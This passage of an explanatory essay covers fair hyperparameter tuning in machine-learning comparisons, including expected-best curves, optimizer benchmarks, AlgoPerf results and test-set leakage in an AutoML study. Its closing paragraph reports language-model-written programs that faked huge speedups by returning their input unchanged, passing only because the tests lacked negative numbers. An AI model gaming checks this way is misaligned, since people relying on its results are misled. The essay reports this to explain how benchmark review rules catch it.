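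Finally, the volunteer publishes every setting tried, with its validation score and running time, including crashed runs and early experiments. Readers can then see whether a winning value lay at the edge of the range searched, and work out how the comparison would have gone with a smaller budget.

### The winner can change with the budget

In *Show Your Work* (2019), Dodge and colleagues suggested replacing the single best validation score with a curve that shows the expected best score for each number of tries. Nobody has to repeat the search to draw it. If x₁ to x_N are the scores from N random tries, sorted from lowest to highest, then

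expected best of n tries = Σ xₖ × [(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ]

The bracket is the probability that xₖ is the highest of n scores drawn at random from the list. For two tries from a list of five, the brackets are 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36. Applied to the marsh recordings, the formula gives:

| Tries | New network | Current network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.0 | 83.0 |
| 2 | 82.9 | 84.1 |
| 3 | 85.6 | 84.7 |
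| 5 | 88.0 | 85.3 |

Someone with time for only one or two tries should keep the current network. The new one is better only for people who can tune it, and a table of best scores would not have shown this.

The curve can also reveal an unfair tuning budget in someone else's work. Dodge and colleagues used it to estimate how much tuning went into earlier results. In one example, researchers had given the baselines too few tries, and in another, the researchers had apparently used about 18 days of processor time without reporting it.

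The formula tends to give values that are too low because it allows the same try to be drawn more than once. It puts the new network's best of five at 88.0, although the best of its five actual tries was 90. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) shows that the estimate is biased and derives an unbiased alternative, which averages over every possible group of n different tries. For two tries from the marsh data, this gives exactly 84.4 for both networks, so the current network's lead of 1.2 points disappears.

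An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one study, so *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) compares three estimators on variance as well as bias. It helps to run many more tries than the largest budget on the curve.

In *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to optimizers on nine tasks involving images, text and artificial data. They compared Adam, the forerunner of AdamW, with versions of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), an older method that moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. For each optimizer, they collected many results from random settings, then drew small groups of them to simulate searches of different sizes.

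Tuning only Adam's learning rate and leaving its other three hyperparameters at their defaults was the most reliable choice, however many settings were tried. The SGD methods did about 20% worse with few tries and about 10% worse with many. On the classification tasks, tuning fewer hyperparameters gave better average results for both Adam and SGD up to about 16 tries. With more tries, tuning all of them worked better on some of the tasks. For classifying film reviews, tuning only the learning rate was the best option with about 80% probability when there were few tries, but tuning all of Adam's hyperparameters was likely to work better after about 50.

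These results depend on the search ranges. Teja S and colleagues derived the ranges from settings that had already worked well on tasks from the same collection, so their early tries were better than a newcomer's would be. They did this for every optimizer, but someone facing a very different task might need more tries than the curves show.

### Three meanings of "equal"

Two methods can have equal numbers of tries, equal computation or equal human effort, and the choice can decide the result.

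Giving each method the same number of tries favours slow methods, because each of their tries uses more computation. Suppose the new bittern network takes two hours to train and the current one takes one hour. Five tries of the new network take ten hours, enough time for ten tries of the current one. By the bell-curve formula from the recommender cases, going from five tries to ten would raise the current network's expected best validation score by about 0.8 points. Some of that gain would be luck, but it could still remove a noticeable part of a two-point lead.

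Equal computation favours fast methods, sometimes heavily. The linear model EASE could have run 1,200 times in the time NeuMF took to train once on film ratings, though EASE has so little to tune that nearly all of those runs would be useless. Teja S and colleagues repeated their analysis with a limit on training steps instead of tries and got almost the same pattern, because their optimizers needed about the same computation per step. The two limits might not give such similar results for models as different as NeuMF and EASE.

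Human effort is the hardest to equalize, because it includes what people already know. A few settings chosen by someone with years of experience can beat hundreds tried by a newcomer, as the retests of matrix factorization showed. Automatic search reduces this advantage, but someone still has to choose the ranges to search.

The fair way to allot tuning depends on who will use the results. A company with a fixed computing budget should give every method the same share of it. A scientist who wants to know how well each method can do should tune each one until further tries barely improve its results. If the methods need very different numbers of tries, a paper can report both comparisons. Any of these choices is better than leaving the tuning budget unstated.

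### Making the tuning part of the method

AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms, treats the hyperparameter search range and tuning rules as part of each method. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) explain that an optimizer with unset hyperparameters is only a template, so it can't be compared with others until someone specifies how to set them.

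One experiment compared AdamW with itself, using two hyperparameter search ranges, a broad one and a narrow one that lay entirely inside it. The researchers drew 100 settings from each range and simulated searches of 20 tries. The narrow range gave better results on all eight tasks, although the broad range would do at least as well with enough tries, because it contains every setting in the narrow one. For ResNet-50, an image classifier, the typical error was 23.3% with the narrow range and 24.3% with the broad one. Both ranges looked reasonable in advance, so a researcher could raise a baseline's error by one percentage point without doing anything a reviewer would notice.

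AlgoPerf lets entrants choose the hyperparameter range for their own method, so nobody has to rely on a competitor to tune it. The benchmark measures how long each entry takes to train several neural networks to a set accuracy on identical hardware. Entrants can't choose different settings for different tasks, except for the batch size.

The competition has two tracks. In the tuned track, the organisers draw five settings from the entrant's range, keep the fastest result, repeat this five times and take the median. In the self-tuning track, an entry must either use one setting for everything or tune during the timed run.

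*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes the first competition, which provides the most recent results for the tuned track. Distributed Shampoo, an optimizer that works on whole matrices as Muon does, won that track, training about 28% faster on average than a tuned NAdamW. In the self-tuning track, only Schedule-Free AdamW beat the baseline, by about 8%. It averages the weights over time, so nobody has to decide in advance how the learning rate should fall.

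*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results for the self-tuning track, with 13 entries and nine tasks. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW won again, with a score of 0.568 out of 1. The runner-up, at 0.519, was nominally AdEMAMix. But it introduced that optimizer's slower average of past gradients so gradually that the average would have needed 500,000 steps to reach full strength, and the tasks were planned to run for at most about 113,000. It was in effect a well-tuned AdamW, and it beat eleven other entries, including Muon. An entry that really used the slow average came twelfth.

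Other experiments in the same study show how much the answer depends on tuning. Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 settings for each of four optimizers on all nine tasks. The table compares each optimizer's best single setting for all nine tasks with its best setting for each task. A score of 1 means an optimizer reached the targets in roughly the time allowed, and a higher score means it was faster.

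| Optimizer | One setting for all tasks | Best setting for each task |
|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| Muon | 0.93 | 1.97 |
| DiLoCo | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| AdEMAMix | 0.58 | 1.40 |

NAdamW is best for someone who wants a single setting, and Muon is best for someone who can tune it for each task. With five tries or fewer, the expected winner was DiLoCo, which alternates ordinary AdamW steps with larger combined ones. DiLoCo's win was probably due largely to the search ranges. Its learning rates spanned only about a factor of three, while NAdamW's spanned a factor of 500, so a random try with NAdamW was much more likely to do very badly.

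The competition rankings are also sensitive to the accuracy the organisers require. When they made every target 10% easier, the real AdEMAMix entry rose from twelfth to second and the AdamW lookalike fell from second to seventh. A method that narrowly misses a target gets no credit for that task, however fast it was until then.

### A time limit that one program ignored

A comparison can look fair and still give one method more computation. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) describe how this happened when they tested Orcetra, their program for choosing and tuning models automatically (AutoML). They compared it with two established AutoML tools, FLAML and AutoGluon, on 513 datasets with a limit of 60 seconds each. Orcetra had the best score on 57.1% of the datasets, AutoGluon on 21.6% and FLAML on 10.9%. If Orcetra and either tool were equally good, the chance of such a lopsided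 result between them would be below 1 in 10²⁰.

The comparison had two serious faults. Orcetra checked the clock only before it started training a model, so it always finished any model it had started. It used a median of 120 seconds per dataset, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon. It also scored every candidate model on the test set and reported the best score, while the other two tools chose their models using only training data.

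Zhang and Zhao then repeated the comparison on 143 of the datasets. They enforced the time limit from outside the program, gave each tool an equal share of the processor, and made Orcetra choose its model on validation data. Orcetra's share of wins fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, compared with 28.0% for FLAML and 27.3% for AutoGluon. The remaining differences were no larger than chance would produce.

To see how much the test data had helped, they scored the same searches in two ways on 104 datasets. Orcetra won 37.5% of the time when it chose its model by test score and 32.7% when it chose by validation score, a difference of 4.8 points. They attribute most of the rest of the fall to unequal computation. This is plausible because FLAML won more than twice as often once it had a fair share of the processor. But the repeat changed several things at once, so its results don't show how much the time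 limit alone mattered.

An earlier experiment casts some doubt on the explanation. Zhang and Zhao ran Orcetra against FLAML alone with a 30-second limit, one dataset at a time. Both tools used about 30 seconds on a typical dataset, yet Orcetra won on 78.4% of them, so extra time can't explain much of its lead. The corrected search tried a median of 16 models per dataset, compared with 48 in another early run, and more tries give more chances of a lucky test score. Choosing models on test data may therefore have added more than 4.8 points in the original experiments.

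Small score inflation can produce many false wins. Choosing by test score raised Orcetra's accuracy by only 0.27 points on average, and didn't raise it on two-thirds of the classification datasets. But its median lead over the better of its two rivals in the original experiment was 0.10 points.

### Why mixing two ways of tuning is unfair

Orcetra had an advantage because only it used the test data to choose a model. If all three programs had done so, the ranking might have been roughly right. Fregonara and colleagues' tests on 36,000 models show how much results depend on treating every model alike.

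One study compared eight models on each of five benchmarks, giving 40 model-benchmark pairs. Tuning every model on test data changed the model's rank in only two of the 40 pairs. When just one model was tuned on test data and its rivals were tuned on validation data, that model moved above at least one rival in 18 of the 40.

The results of three language models on one of the benchmarks show why. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the figures are average test accuracies in percent.

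| Model | Tuned on validation data | Tuned on test data |
|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 68.53 | 70.45 |
| ALBERT | 68.35 | 70.03 |
| BERT | 67.85 | 69.60 |

The order is the same in both columns. But someone who compares BERT's 69.60 with the other two models' scores from the first column will conclude that BERT is the best of the three. In general,

reported gap = fair gap + (inflation of A − inflation of B)

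If tuning on the test data inflated both models' scores by about the same amount, the inflation nearly cancels out in the gap between them. If only model A was tuned that way, the measured gap includes all of its inflation.

The cancellation is only approximate. On the same benchmark, RoBERTa gained 1.26 points from the test data and DistilBERT gained 2.81, so a narrow lead can still reverse. Both rank changes in the study were between models too close to separate anyway. The inflation also grows with the number of tries, and Fregonara and colleagues gave every model 30. If one model had 300 tries on the test data and another had three, the bracket would be much larger. They used only random search and acknowledge that a search method that learns from earlier tries could exploit the test data more.

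For 35 of the 40 models, the inflation was smaller than the normal variation between runs, which makes it hard to notice in a single run. It still matters because it always pushes the score up. Averaging over many runs reduces the noise but doesn't remove the inflation.

If researchers have to compare a new model with published scores that others got by tuning on test data, they can tune the new model on the test data too, with the same number of tries, and say so. This is not a reason to start tuning on test data in other comparisons. If the older models are available, it is better to retune all the models on validation data.

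### Cost, copied scores and the referee's own bias

The most serious objection to running comparisons this way is the amount of computing it takes. Scoring the entries in the first AlgoPerf competition took about 49,240 hours on machines with eight graphics processors each. Fregonara and colleagues needed only about 8,000 processor hours for their 36,000 models because each model took about 13 minutes. It is impractical to train a model with hundreds of billions of weights 30 times with different settings just to tune a competing method.

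Researchers can reduce the compute needed for tuning by tuning small models and using the results to predict good settings for large ones, although the disputes over Muon show that a wrong prediction can hurt one method more than another. They can also cut the tuning budget equally for all methods and publish the curve, so that readers know the result holds only for small budgets. If they don't have the compute to tune the rival at all, they can still report what their own model achieved, but they can't claim that it is better.

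Copying a rival's published score can make a comparison unfair, because the people who published it may have been tuning for a different goal. Dahl and colleagues trained the same image classifier with AdamW under two schedules, one of 186,666 steps and one of 233,333. Both ended with an error between 22.4% and 23.0%. Researchers who want the lowest possible error have good reason to choose the longer schedule, to be safe. Someone who later reached the same error in 186,666 steps with a new optimizer could then report a 25% speedup over the published result, although AdamW could have done the same.

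Scores copied from another paper are safe to compare against only if the data, code and tuning rules are the same. It is more useful to copy the paper's hyperparameter settings and include them among those tried in a proper search.

People who retest other researchers' methods can be biased too. A critic who expects a simple baseline to win may stop tuning the complex model as soon as it loses. Dahl and colleagues note that supporters of any method can always find fault with the details of a comparison, and that retests shift too much of the burden of proof away from the inventors. Zhang and Zhao avoided part of this problem by investigating their own program, but they ran AutoGluon without one of its optional models, which can only have made AutoGluon look worse. Critics need the same safeguards as inventors, which are to choose the ranges and budgets in advance and publish every try.

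### Who can check the comparison

A method's inventors are well placed to find mistakes in how others run it. Aaron Defazio, who led the work on Schedule-Free AdamW, took part in discussions that led to fixes to its AlgoPerf entry. In the earlier entry, the statistics in one part of the network had been calculated for different weights from those used in the test. The corrected version scored 0.568, up from 0.467, but it also included other changes.

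A method's inventors don't always reply when contacted, and they aren't neutral. A sensible rule is to invite them to correct errors and suggest hyperparameter search ranges, then give every method the same tuning budget whatever they say.

A shared contest gives every entrant a reason to get the best results from their own method, and lets the organisers check the winning claims. *What Parameter Golf taught us*, from OpenAI, reports that the organisers of a 2026 contest reproduced every entry on the main leaderboard. It also reports that some of the strongest results came from careful tuning of existing components, which few researchers could have published as a new method. However, a contest's results apply only to the question its organisers set, and a small change in the target can change the rankings, as it did in AlgoPerf.

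Reviewers can catch many problems by asking for much less. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge and colleagues recommended a checklist that covers the hardware, the running time, the range of each hyperparameter and the number of tries. Zhang and Zhao would add a column for the time each method used, which would have exposed Orcetra's overruns immediately. They also suggest tracing how many times the program uses a test-set result to make a decision. For a fair final score, the program should read test-set results only after every choice about the model is final. A checklist helps reviewers spot missing information, but it can't show whether the hyperparameter ranges were well chosen.

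Language models may soon do some of this work routinely. Ellington and colleagues have shown that a language model can write a respectable baseline for a scientific task in a single attempt, so a journal could ask for one with every submission. This baseline would rarely be the strongest competing method, but it would show when half an hour of ordinary modelling does as well as the new method.

Automatic baselines need checking too. In Chen's benchmark, two programs written by a language model appeared to run 61,000 times as fast as the originals, but they only returned their input unchanged. The task was to replace negative numbers with zero, and the test data contained only positive numbers, so every answer was correct. The benchmark caught both programs with an automatic rule that held back any speedup above tenfold for a person to review.
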